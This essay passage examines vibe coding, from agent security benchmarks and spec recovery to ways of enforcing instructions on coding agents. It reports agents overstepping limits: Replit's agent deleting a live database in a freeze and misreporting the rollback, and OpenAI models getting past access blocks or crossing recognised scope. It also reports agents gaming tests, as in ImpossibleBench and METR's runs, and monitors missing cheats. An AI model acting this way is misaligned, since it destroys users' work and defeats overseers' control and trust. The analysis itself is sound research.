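move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word "remote" matters because, in plain English, "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying within the remote computer, from the controller to the remote computer, or the other way round. Councilman and colleagues meant the first, but all six models they tried wrote code for the second.

The notation is about as long as English. The paper's five pairs of English descriptions and formal queries total 66 words of English and 68 of notation, counting each file path or setting as one word. The notation is shorter when the English already names both machines, and longer when "ensure its configuration file exists" has to become an explicit rule about what to do if the file doesn't exist. It can stay short because experts have built a store of facts by hand. A user can write "install numpy", for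 instance, and the store supplies the package's actual name on each operating system.

In the full design, a model would translate the user's description into a query, which the user would read and confirm. Another model would write the Ansible program, and a verifier called Astrogator would check the program against the query. The experiment tested only the last step. For 21 common tasks, the researchers wrote the queries by hand, and one large model from OpenAI and five small open ones wrote 1,260 programs. Of these, 334 passed tests on real systems. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83 percent) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92 percent). Of the programs it accepted, 80 percent were correct, compared with 27 percent of all the programs. Current models would presumably write far more correct programs, but the experiment did not test whether people without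 training can spot a mistake in a query.

Astrogator rejected some correct programs because its store of facts allowed only one answer. For one task, it rejected 22 programs because it required `LC_ALL=C` in a settings file, although `LC_ALL="C"` works just as well.

Most of the wrong programs that Astrogator accepted were for a task that involved copying a file. All 60 programs for that task were wrong, and Astrogator accepted 49 of them, even though the notation was supposed to remove the ambiguity about where to copy the file from. It accepted programs that copied from the controller because they would give the right result if the controller happened to hold a file with the same contents. Astrogator lists such assumptions in its output and relies on the user to read them and object.

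## What is lost when vibe coding replaces specifications and tests

Astrogator's list of assumptions helps only the users who read it, and people who vibe code read little of what a model gives them. In the strict form of vibe coding, they also write no specification or tests. A specification records what somebody wanted, and writing one brings up decisions that a model would otherwise make without the user's input. Tests check a program against something outside its own code, and anyone can rerun them after a change. People who write specifications and tests also tend to understand the program. Vibe coding puts all five benefits at risk, but some are much easier to recover than others.

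### How much people read, test and edit

Sarkar and Drosos analysed five videos that four programmers made of themselves at work. All four read code, but very fast, jumping between comments, function names, and the green and red highlighting that marks added and deleted lines. One accepted a large batch of changes within two seconds.

The programmers tested mainly by running the application and looking at the result. One learned this way that a chat program needed a stop button, but skipped the test of another component, apparently to keep the video moving.

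The programmers edited by hand when typing a request would have taken longer, or when the model had almost got something right. One sometimes raced the model to find the right place in the code, and stopped it if they found the place first. Another refused to fix an error by hand because Karpathy's post recommends leaving errors to the model.

This quick scanning worked because the programmers already knew what such code should look like. One of them doubted that the average vibe coder could repair the overcomplicated code that models sometimes write. The programmers were also performing for an audience, which may have changed how they worked.

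### Recovering a record from the conversation

A conversation with a coding agent contains a lot of information about what the person wanted, but it is scattered among prompts, corrections and dead ends. In *AfterVibe*, published in July 2026, Matteo Paltenghi and Satish Chandra of Meta tested whether a model can turn a finished conversation into a specification. They use "vibe coding" broadly, for any change that a developer makes by talking to an agent, including changes that colleagues later review. Their method has three steps:

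1. A model reads the conversation and the resulting code, and writes a specification in prose. It covers the purpose of the change, the design decisions that matter, and facts that nobody could work out from the existing code, such as an exact threshold. A list of required behaviours follows.
2. A "blind" agent, which has seen neither the conversation nor the new code, tries to rebuild the change from the specification. It can read the rest of the company's code.
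3. Automatic graders compare the rebuilt code with the original.

The graders run the tests from the original session, check a list of conditions that a model drew up without seeing the specification, and give an overall verdict. The score is:

> 3 × (share of tests passed) + 2 × (share of conditions met) + 1 if the overall verdict is favourable

One of the changes concerned a program that deletes a customer's leftover records. The program had to skip a customer only if two lists were both empty. The developer's summary left this out, and an agent that worked from the summary wrote a program that stopped as soon as either list was empty. That program passed neither of the two tests and met 3 of the 12 conditions, scoring 0.5 out of 6. The agent that worked from the recovered specification, which was less than a tenth as long as the code change, scored the full 6.

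Across 68 graded changes, the recovered specifications scored 5.06 on average, compared with 4.23 for the developers' summaries. The summaries were much shorter, but length explains only part of the difference, since recovered specifications of about the same length still scored 4.81. About 54 percent of the rebuilt changes satisfied all three graders.

Paltenghi and Chandra then had a model revise the weaker specifications up to three times, which raised the average to 5.74. This average is inflated because it counts only the best attempt for each change, and because the revising model was given both the original code and the conditions that the rebuilt code had failed.

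A good score shows only that the specification describes what the original code does, which may not be what the developer wanted, because the method counts any behaviour the developer accepted as a requirement. If the shop had accepted the program that returns [1,2,3,4], the recovered specification would require one copy of each number. That could still help, because someone at the shop who would never look at `dict.fromkeys` might read "keep one copy of each number" and object. Paltenghi and Chandra hope that people will review specifications instead of code, but they have not yet tested how well this works.

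A company that keeps its conversations can recover much of the record, but the conversations won't contain decisions that nobody made.

### Decisions that nobody makes

In a video that Sarkar and Drosos considered, a programmer building an exchange-rate application asked for historical rates. The programmer wanted a range of dates but didn't say so, and the model added a control for picking a single date. The programmer thought this was good enough and carried on. Later the programmer asked for a date range in another part of the application, but the new code still fetched only one date. The programmer blamed the earlier choice, which the model had probably copied.

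Sarkar and Drosos call this effect "context momentum". A written specification might have prevented it, since anyone describing the date control would probably ask how many dates it should accept. The programmer could at least see the date control, whereas many decisions about security are invisible in normal use.

When people describe the features they want, they typically leave out requirements such as security. "Customers can log in with a password" describes what should happen when people use the program as intended, and one successful login shows that the feature works. Security concerns what must never happen, whoever uses the program and whatever they send it, so no demonstration can prove that a program is secure. A site that stores passwords in readable form looks the same as one that scrambles them, and its owner may not know that passwords need scrambling.

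### Programs that work but are not secure

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often coding agents meet such unstated requirements. They found open-source Python projects in which programmers had written a feature with a security flaw and later fixed the flaw. For each project, they took the version before the fix, removed the feature, and had a model write a request describing only what the feature should do. A coding agent then had to add the feature back.

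The researchers checked each result with two sets of tests, mostly taken from the projects. One set checked that the feature worked, and the other that the old flaw was absent. They kept a task only if the original flawed code passed the first set and failed the second, while the repaired code passed both, which left 186 tasks. The reference solutions averaged 175 lines, in projects that averaged 236,000 lines.

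One task comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The agent had to write the function that checks a password. Its function correctly rejected login attempts on accounts with no usable password, but it did so immediately. Django takes longer to reject a username that doesn't exist, so an attacker who times the replies can find out which accounts are real. Hardly anyone asking for a login page would think to request the secure version, which runs a slow, otherwise unnecessary calculation so that all the replies take about the same time.

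The agent that produced the most working solutions, which used Claude Sonnet 4, solved 57.0 percent of the tasks, but its solutions were both working and secure in only 11.8 percent. About four in five of its working solutions were therefore insecure, even though the researchers had given it a general reminder about security. When they named the exact type of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks with working and secure solutions rose to only 15.1 percent.

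Newer models do better. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends the test to 200 tasks, and Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports the company's results from September. The last column here follows from the other two:

| Model and agent software | Works | Works and is secure | Working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent (Zhao and colleagues) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
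| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |

Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it has an interest in bad results. However, its *Is AI coding safe?* describes a rerun of four of the original experiments in which every score came within six points of the researchers' published score. The share of secure solutions has roughly tripled from Sonnet 4 to the newest models, but more than half of the newest models' working solutions are still insecure.

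The benchmark doesn't show that models write less secure code than people. Human programmers got every one of these features wrong at first, so their original code would score zero. Because the features were chosen for those mistakes, they are also probably harder to implement securely than most. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues raise a different objection, that existing benchmarks don't recreate the situations in which human programmers introduced flaws and so don't allow a fair comparison between people and agents.

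### Flaws in applications that people use

For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 applications from GitHub in which coding agents had written at least 90 percent of the code, and examined 200 that were publicly available online. AI auditors searched for flaws, and two of the researchers had to agree that an attacker could exploit each one. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, and 91 percent of the 200 applications had at least one. The study had no comparison group of hand-written applications, so it can't show how many flaws vibe coding added.

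The researchers traced 55.5 percent of the flaws to security rules that the program needed but the user's request didn't state. Only 0.8 percent came from users asking for something unsafe, such as encrypting a secret key with an easily broken cipher, although that figure counts only cases where the instruction was still on record.

Deng and colleagues also reconstructed the situation just before 70 of the flaws arose and asked an agent running a GPT-5.6 model for the same feature. With a short, ordinary request, the flaw came back in 25.7 percent of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0 percent, so the agent could evidently write safer code than it had by default. But a detailed request with technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7 percent. The researchers think the agent followed the detailed instructions more literally and relied less on its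 own judgement. If so, a request that specifies how to build a feature but omits what it must prevent can lead to less secure code than a request with very little detail.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

People who don't write tests can ask the model to write them. Suppose the shop does this after asking for duplicates to be removed. The model might add:

```python
assert remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,2,3,4]
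```

The test passes and the model reports success, but the shop wanted [1,3,4]. The model has put the same misreading into both the code and the test. It may have interpreted the request the same way both times, or it may have based the test on what the code does. The shop now has less reason to check the list than it would have had without the test.

A test is useful as a check to the extent that its author can be right when the code's author is wrong. Suppose a model misreads ten requests in a hundred. If a separate tester misreads as many, but independently of the model, both will misread only about one request in a hundred. If the tests always share the model's misreading, they will catch none of the ten mistakes.

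People's mistakes aren't fully independent either. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance.

Still, a human tester who knows the shop has information that the model lacks, while another copy of the model has the same tendencies and works from the same request. When Paltenghi and Chandra had agents rebuild each change three times, pairs of failed attempts were almost as similar as pairs of successful ones (0.86 and 0.89, compared with 0.18 for unrelated changes). They conclude that a vague specification leads separate agents to the same wrong solution. Similar text is only rough evidence of this, since two programs can look alike and fail for different reasons, but the result fits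 the semantic collapse that Richter and Papadakis found.

With security, the more likely problem is that the model writes no relevant test. *SecureVibe* (2026) compares how agents worked when they produced secure and insecure code, and finds that when the code was insecure, the agents usually had not planned or tested for the unstated requirements. Asking an agent to review its own work may not help much. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, this request lowered the rate at which flaws came back by less than two percentage points.

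A report that all tests have passed can also be very weak evidence that the agent did the work. As a control, Paltenghi and Chandra ran the tests from each conversation on the code as it was before the change, and the tests passed in 58 percent of cases. Many were older than the conversation or checked little more than that the program could be built. The separately written conditions never passed on the old code. But when the researchers removed about half of a change, the conditions still passed in 47 percent of cases, so even a well-designed automatic check can miss incomplete work.

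Tests written by the same model that wrote the code catch slips, such as a program that crashes on an empty list when the model meant it to return an empty list. To catch the model's misreadings of the request, the tests need information from outside the model. The shop could supply it by rejecting the one-line test above, as users do in TiCoder, but somebody has to show the shop the test.

### Changing the program later

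Most programs that people keep using need changes, and a change to one part can break another. Even a test that only records what the program currently does can catch such a break. If an agent rewrites the shop's program to make it faster and the list comes out differently, the test will fail and somebody can find out why. Without tests, the shop would have to try out every feature again after every change, and in vibe coding changes come quickly. The applications that Deng and colleagues collected had a median of 8,254 lines of code, and for half of them the first and last recorded changes were less than nine days apart.

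Some of the flaws they found arose this way. In one application, an agent added a check so that only programs with a valid key could use a new group of functions, but it left open eleven older functions that needed the same protection. In another, the agent bypassed a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a username and password written into the code. The error disappeared and the application seemed to work again. Protections applied inconsistently accounted for 9.3 percent of the flaws, and repairs that weakened security accounted for another 8.4 percent.

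A written rule that every request needs a valid key would have applied to the old functions as well as the new ones. Someone could also have turned it into a test that sends each function a request without a key and checks that it is refused. But the rule has to be somewhere the agent will look. One agent left a note in the code that password checking still had to be added and that the program should let people in for now. Nobody returned to the note before the application went online.

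Tests that record a misreading can make it harder to correct. If the shop notices the mistake and asks for [1,3,4], the old test will fail as soon as the agent corrects the program. An agent that tries to keep every test passing might then undo the correction. A sentence saying which customers the shop wants to write to would show that the test is wrong.

### What Naur thought a program was

Peter Naur, who wrote the line-breaking program, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that specifications and tests can't replace a person who understands the program. In his view, the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build as they work, which he called a theory. People who have the theory of a program can explain how its parts relate to the world outside and why they are built as they are, and can see where a requested change fits.

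In Naur's best example, a second group of programmers wanted to extend a compiler to a slightly larger language. They had the full code and documentation, and could ask the original team for advice. Even so, several of their proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and added patches that would have spoiled its design. The original team saw this at once and suggested simpler solutions. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the original team's help, its original structure was still visible, but the additions had made that structure useless. Naur concluded that documents can't pass on the theory of a program, and that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up.

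With vibe coding, there may never have been such a team. The people at the shop know why they want the list, so they have part of the theory, but perhaps nobody knows why the code is structured as it is. The model's reasons are lost when the conversation ends unless a tool saves them.

The programmers whom Sarkar and Drosos watched retained more of the theory than Karpathy's description suggests. As they scanned the code, they noted its main parts so that they could judge the next set of changes. One realised that a related file might also need changing, although the tool hadn't suggested it. The person who had a model draw an animated diagram understood less, asking at the end, "how did we do this?", and planned to read the code afterwards to learn from it. Five videos can't show how much understanding people lose over months of working this way, and nobody has measured it.

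*AfterVibe* provides some evidence against Naur's stronger claim, since agents rebuilt many changes correctly from a document. However, the agents could read all the surrounding code and only had to reproduce a change, whereas the second group in Naur's example went wrong when it tried to extend the compiler.

Naur also thought that if a program's theory was lost, a new team might do better to throw the code away and start again. Language models have made rewriting much easier. If an agent can rebuild a small tool in an afternoon, it hardly matters that nobody understands the old version. It matters more for a system that holds ten years of customers' records, because the new version has to handle all the old data and somebody has to know what that data means.

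### What there was to lose

Many programs never had any of these benefits, so it is unfair to compare vibe coding with an ideal project with careful specifications and thorough tests. In the study by Paltenghi and Chandra, developers at a large software company that reviews its code still left out of their summaries rules that an agent needed. For those changes, a recovered specification would be a better record than the one the developers wrote. A model can also write in minutes the tests that a busy programmer would have skipped, and those tests protect the program against later changes even if some of them share the model's misreadings.

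Other programs don't need much protection. The animated diagram only had to look right, and its maker could see whether it did. Only about 11 percent of the 9,041 applications that Deng and colleagues collected were publicly available online. The rest may include many experiments and private tools, though some could be running inside companies, where the researchers couldn't reach them.

The loss matters when a mistake can do harm before anyone notices it, especially to people who had no part in the conversation. Deng and colleagues found a healthcare provider's site that exposed a large amount of customer information. Its owner could have used the site every day without noticing the exposure, and the customers had no way to check. The loss also matters more the longer people depend on a program, because each change could break an unstated requirement.

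Someone has to do the checking that vibe coding leaves out, and that is expensive. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions to Endor Labs' tasks for about $10 each. But the same run created roughly $7,800 worth of human review, because nobody could tell which solutions were secure without reading them all. The reasoning is sound, though the estimate suits a company that sells security tools. Tests for the unstated requirements would have picked out the secure solutions automatically. The benchmark had such tests, but only because programmers had already discovered each flaw and written a test for it.

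## Understanding an instruction and being bound by it

In most of the cases so far, software went wrong because a request left something out or because a model misread it. But a coding agent can do something other than what was asked even when the request is complete and clear. People who argue about programming in English often treat understanding an instruction and following it as the same thing, perhaps because compilers do both at once.

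Suppose a programmer marks a product's price as a constant. In many programming languages that mark has a fixed meaning, so the compiler can't misinterpret it, and the compiler rejects any program that changes the price. The price will stay as written, even if it is wrong.

An instruction in a prompt affects a model's behaviour only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that come next. For example, "Do not change the price" makes a change much less likely but doesn't rule it out. So a model can explain the instruction correctly when asked and still change the price.

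### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service that lets people make software by describing it. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. He had also told Replit's coding agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). According to SaaStr's account, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

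During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier state couldn't restore the data, but he tried it anyway and it worked.

Ambiguity is an unlikely explanation, because no sensible reading of "freeze" allows an agent to delete the live database without asking. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to breaking explicit instructions and to "panicking" when database queries came back empty. This confession is weak evidence that the agent had understood the freeze, because a model confronted with a deleted database will probably produce a fitting confession whether or not the instruction affected its earlier actions. This agent had also just been wrong about the rollback. Lemkin clearly gave the order, and nothing in the system stopped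 the command.

Replit's agent could change live data because the application used one database for both development and real customers. SaaStr admits it never suspected this. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live data, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation so that the agent could give correct advice about recovery.

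Replit now states in that documentation that "Agent is not able to modify the production database". The agent can usually read a copy of the live data. If the agent changes the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, the change reaches the live database only when the user publishes a new version and approves it.

Replit thus enforced the instruction through permissions. It no longer matters whether the agent understands "don't touch the live data", since its commands can't reach that data. But the approval step still depends on the user, who may approve removing a column full of phone numbers without reading the warning.

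The code freeze remained only an instruction. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote on 20 July that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in applications like Replit, and the agent broke another freeze seconds later. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode solves this. But a code freeze is no harder to define than a locked database. The service could withdraw the agent's permission to change files until the user restores it, so the problem seems to lie in the product rather than in English.

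### Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

The developers' own reports from 2026 suggest that such incidents won't become rare just because models get better at understanding what people mean.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask participants to submit results on GitHub, where anyone can see them. The model got past restrictions that should have blocked outside access and submitted its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and later used its method.

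The two sets of instructions conflicted, which left a little room for interpretation. A new employee might also have wondered which to follow, although "only to Slack" is fairly clear. But an employee in doubt would normally ask someone, not spend an hour getting around a block. In another case, a security check stopped the model, and it wrote in its comments to the user that it was taking steps to get around the check.

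OpenAI found that its models also became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An agent may therefore understand an instruction at the start and act hours later as if it had never received it. Something like this may have happened to Lemkin, who had been vibe coding for more than 100 hours, but nobody has shown that it did.

After pausing access to the model, OpenAI trained it to keep track of instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, since steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access.

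In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In tests, it sometimes went beyond its task without checking with the user, and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done.

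The same model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. These two changes are probably connected. People want an agent to try again when its program fails a test, but to stop when it reaches a limit someone set on purpose. Both may look like obstacles to the agent. Jain said the right balance remains difficult to find.

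The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more direct evidence that a model can recognise a limit and still cross it. It tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised simulated attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

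AISI notes that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. OpenAI reported a different ranking from other tests, in which GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Even if such cases are rare in ordinary use, they can't be failures of comprehension when the limit appears correctly in the model's own reasoning.

Technical limits can fail too. Also in September, a model in training reached a public chatbot even though OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*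 (2026). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of the shelved version.

### Tests that contradict the description

An agent can also meet a formal target exactly and ignore the purpose behind it. As the vericoding experiments showed, models sometimes write a trivial program when an incomplete specification allows one. The models in those experiments had no other instructions to break. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested what models do when the formal target contradicts a written description they were told to follow.

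Researchers took programming tasks that came with tests and altered the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, the altered test might require the function to reject 7. A model can pass by adding an exception for 7, but the function then no longer matches the task description. In a second version of each task, the researchers kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so that the correct output for the same input might be 4 in one test and 5 in the other.

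The prompt told models to follow the description, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The ideal score was therefore zero, and any pass meant that the model had departed from the description. Zhong and colleagues ran eight models on 349 repairs to large open-source projects, taken from a benchmark called SWE-bench, and on 103 hard programming-competition problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-5's results show how much depended on the circumstances:

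| Tasks and conditions | Share of tasks GPT-5 passed |
|---|---|
| Repairs, one altered test | 76% |
| Repairs, contradictory tests | 54% |
| Repairs, contradictory tests, looser prompt | 66% |
| Repairs, contradictory tests, option to call in a person | 9% |
| Competition problems, one altered test | 2.9% |
| Competition problems, contradictory tests | 1% |
| Competition problems, contradictory tests, looser prompt | 92% |

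On the repairs with contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent and o3 passed 49 percent. The average for all eight models was 38 percent.

When only one test was altered, a model might reasonably interpret the test as right and the description as out of date, as happens in real projects. That interpretation contradicted the instructions, but it may partly explain why GPT-5, under the same prompt, passed more tasks with one altered test than with contradictory tests. It can't justify passing contradictory tests, because no program can legitimately return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

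The results partly favour natural language. On the competition problems, a few clear sentences about what to do with a faulty test reduced the share of impossible versions that GPT-5 passed from 92 percent to 1 percent, without significantly affecting how well it solved the original problems. But with the same prompt, o3 still passed 33 percent of the impossible versions, and similar wording worked much less well on the larger repairs.

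Letting the models end the task by asking for a person helped more there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This suggests that some of the cheating happened because the set-up kept prompting the models to retry an impossible task.

Every prompt included the words "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS", in capitals like Lemkin's warnings. But in more than 79 percent of the cases where Claude models passed contradictory tests on the repairs, they had changed the tests. File permissions can enforce this particular rule. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, the models could no longer pass by changing them, but they could still write programs that treated the tests as special cases. Hiding the tests brought the rate of cheating close to zero, but it also made the models worse at the original tasks, because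 they lost useful information.

An observer can't always tell whether a model misunderstood a description or ignored it. In one repair, the description said to replace an outdated setting name with a new one, but the altered test required the program to keep preferring the old name. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and argued that this would keep older software working. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had made up an excuse or misread the task. A second model, which they used as a monitor, accepted the argument. Such monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the competition problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the repairs.

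### How to score a forbidden solution

The eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not apply to current models. But the behaviour still occurred in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR estimates time horizons from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

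METR counts a solution as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
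| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. All three come from the same runs of the same model, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. An automatic scorer records that a submission passed, but somebody has to decide whether the pass counts, based on what the task was for and what its wording allowed. METR thinks the exact wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats.

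### Prose rules with a separate checker

Instructions in prose are easy to write but a model may not follow them, while a test that a machine can enforce may not express what its author wanted. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. "Neurosymbolic" means that the system joins a language model to a program that reasons with exact logical rules. Brooker, who like most of the researchers works at Amazon Web Services, describes their method as an example of making a specification precise through conversation.

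Suppose the shop's written policy is "Customers can return items within 30 days, except sale items." The method turns this policy into an enforceable rule in three steps.

1. **Translation.** A language model picks out the facts the policy depends on and defines a variable for each, such as the number of days since purchase and whether the item was in a sale. It then writes the policy as rules about these variables, in a notation that a solver can process.
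2. **Review.** The author of the policy reads the variables, their descriptions and the rules. *VERAFI* (2025), which covers the same method, notes that every rule comes with a version in ordinary language.
3. **Checking.** When a model later drafts an answer to a customer, the system translates the answer into the same variables, and the solver works out whether it agrees with the rules.

In simplified notation, the shop's rule would be:

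> refund allowed → (days since purchase ≤ 30) and not (sale item)

The review can already help, because the policy doesn't say when the 30 days begin. An owner who reads "days since purchase" may realise that the shop counts from delivery.

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that she can return a sale jacket she bought last week. Expressed in the variables, this answer is 7 days, a sale item and a refund. That contradicts the rule, so the checker rejects the answer, whether the chatbot misunderstood the policy or ignored it. But the rule binds only if every answer must pass the checker before it reaches a customer.

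Bayless and colleagues report that, on their benchmarks, the checker scores above 99 percent for avoiding approval of statements that don't follow from the policy. When accuracy matters most, the system translates the same text several times and tests whether the translations are logically equivalent. The score doesn't measure how many correct answers get through, since a checker that approved nothing would score 100 percent. It also doesn't measure whether the formal policy is correct, so if the owner overlooked "since purchase", the checker will enforce the wrong deadline.

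The method therefore depends on whether people can review rules properly. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) offers encouraging evidence from a related field, the policies that determine who may see or change a company's data. The paper's tool works out exactly which requests a policy allows and has a language model simplify the description. If the simplified version departs too far from the policy, the tool shows the exact one instead. With these descriptions, reviewers' accuracy in assessing policy changes rose from 39 to 93 percent on the part of the task they found hardest, which may also be where such help makes the most difference.

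The machine can check some of the translation itself. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have a model translate a rule into logic, then back into English, and then into logic again. If the two formal versions aren't equivalent, at least one of the translations went wrong. If they are equivalent, the translation is more likely to be right, but a consistent misreading could still go undetected. For example, the model could formalize "remove duplicates", translate the formula back as "keep one copy of each number", and then produce the same formula again. The shop's owner would have to read the intermediate English to notice the misreading.

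### Which instructions a checker can enforce

A checker needs a rule made of definite statements, a way to find out whether each statement is true, and the ability to stop an action before it happens. Replit's database rule easily meets these conditions, because software can detect which database a command is for and whether the command would change it. The refund rule is harder to apply, because a model has to translate each answer and could mistakenly record the jacket as an ordinary item.

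Some instructions fail at the first step because nobody has defined the statements they need. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates prose into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. It reached 96.4 and 100 percent accuracy on two sets of strictly selected examples, after its developers had removed 48 percent of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. For driving law, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary. The system can't express a rule about giving way to ambulances, for instance, unless it has a statement such as "an ambulance is approaching". A car would also need a reliable way to detect the ambulance.

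Most instructions have a part that a checker can enforce and a part that it can't:

| Instruction | What a checker can enforce | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't change the live database" | Blocking every command that would change it | Very little |
| "Show me all changes first" | Making no change without approval | Whether the person reads it |
| "Post results only to Slack" | Blocking every other destination | What counts as a result |
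| "Don't spend too much on my trip" | A limit of, say, 300 euros | Whether a cheaper trip would have been better |
| "Be polite to customers" | A list of forbidden words | Almost everything |
| "Use good judgement" | Nothing | Everything |

People say "use good judgement" because they can't foresee every case and list the right action for each, so a threshold can't replace the instruction. OpenAI gives its models instructions of this kind in its Model Spec, which describes how they should behave. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the document now discusses at length why a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. A developer can train a model towards this and test it on examples, but no solver can check whether an action fits the spirit of a request.

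A second language model can judge such cases, as OpenAI's monitor does. It will catch some mistakes, but it also has to interpret the instruction, so it can't give the kind of guarantee a locked database does.

Enforced rules also block useful actions. An agent that finds a corrupted record in a locked database can't repair it, even if the repair would take seconds. Replit deals with this by letting users edit live data themselves. The concierge robot's owner might block it from cancelling tickets, which is hard to undo, but let it choose between train and taxi. The robot would then have to ask before cancelling, even when cancelling is the best option.

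A shop can treat an agent that answers complaints in the same way, for example by letting it offer up to 50 euros in compensation and blocking anything higher. The checker can guarantee that no customer receives more than 50 euros, but it can't determine whether 20 euros was a fair offer to someone whose wedding dress arrived a day late.
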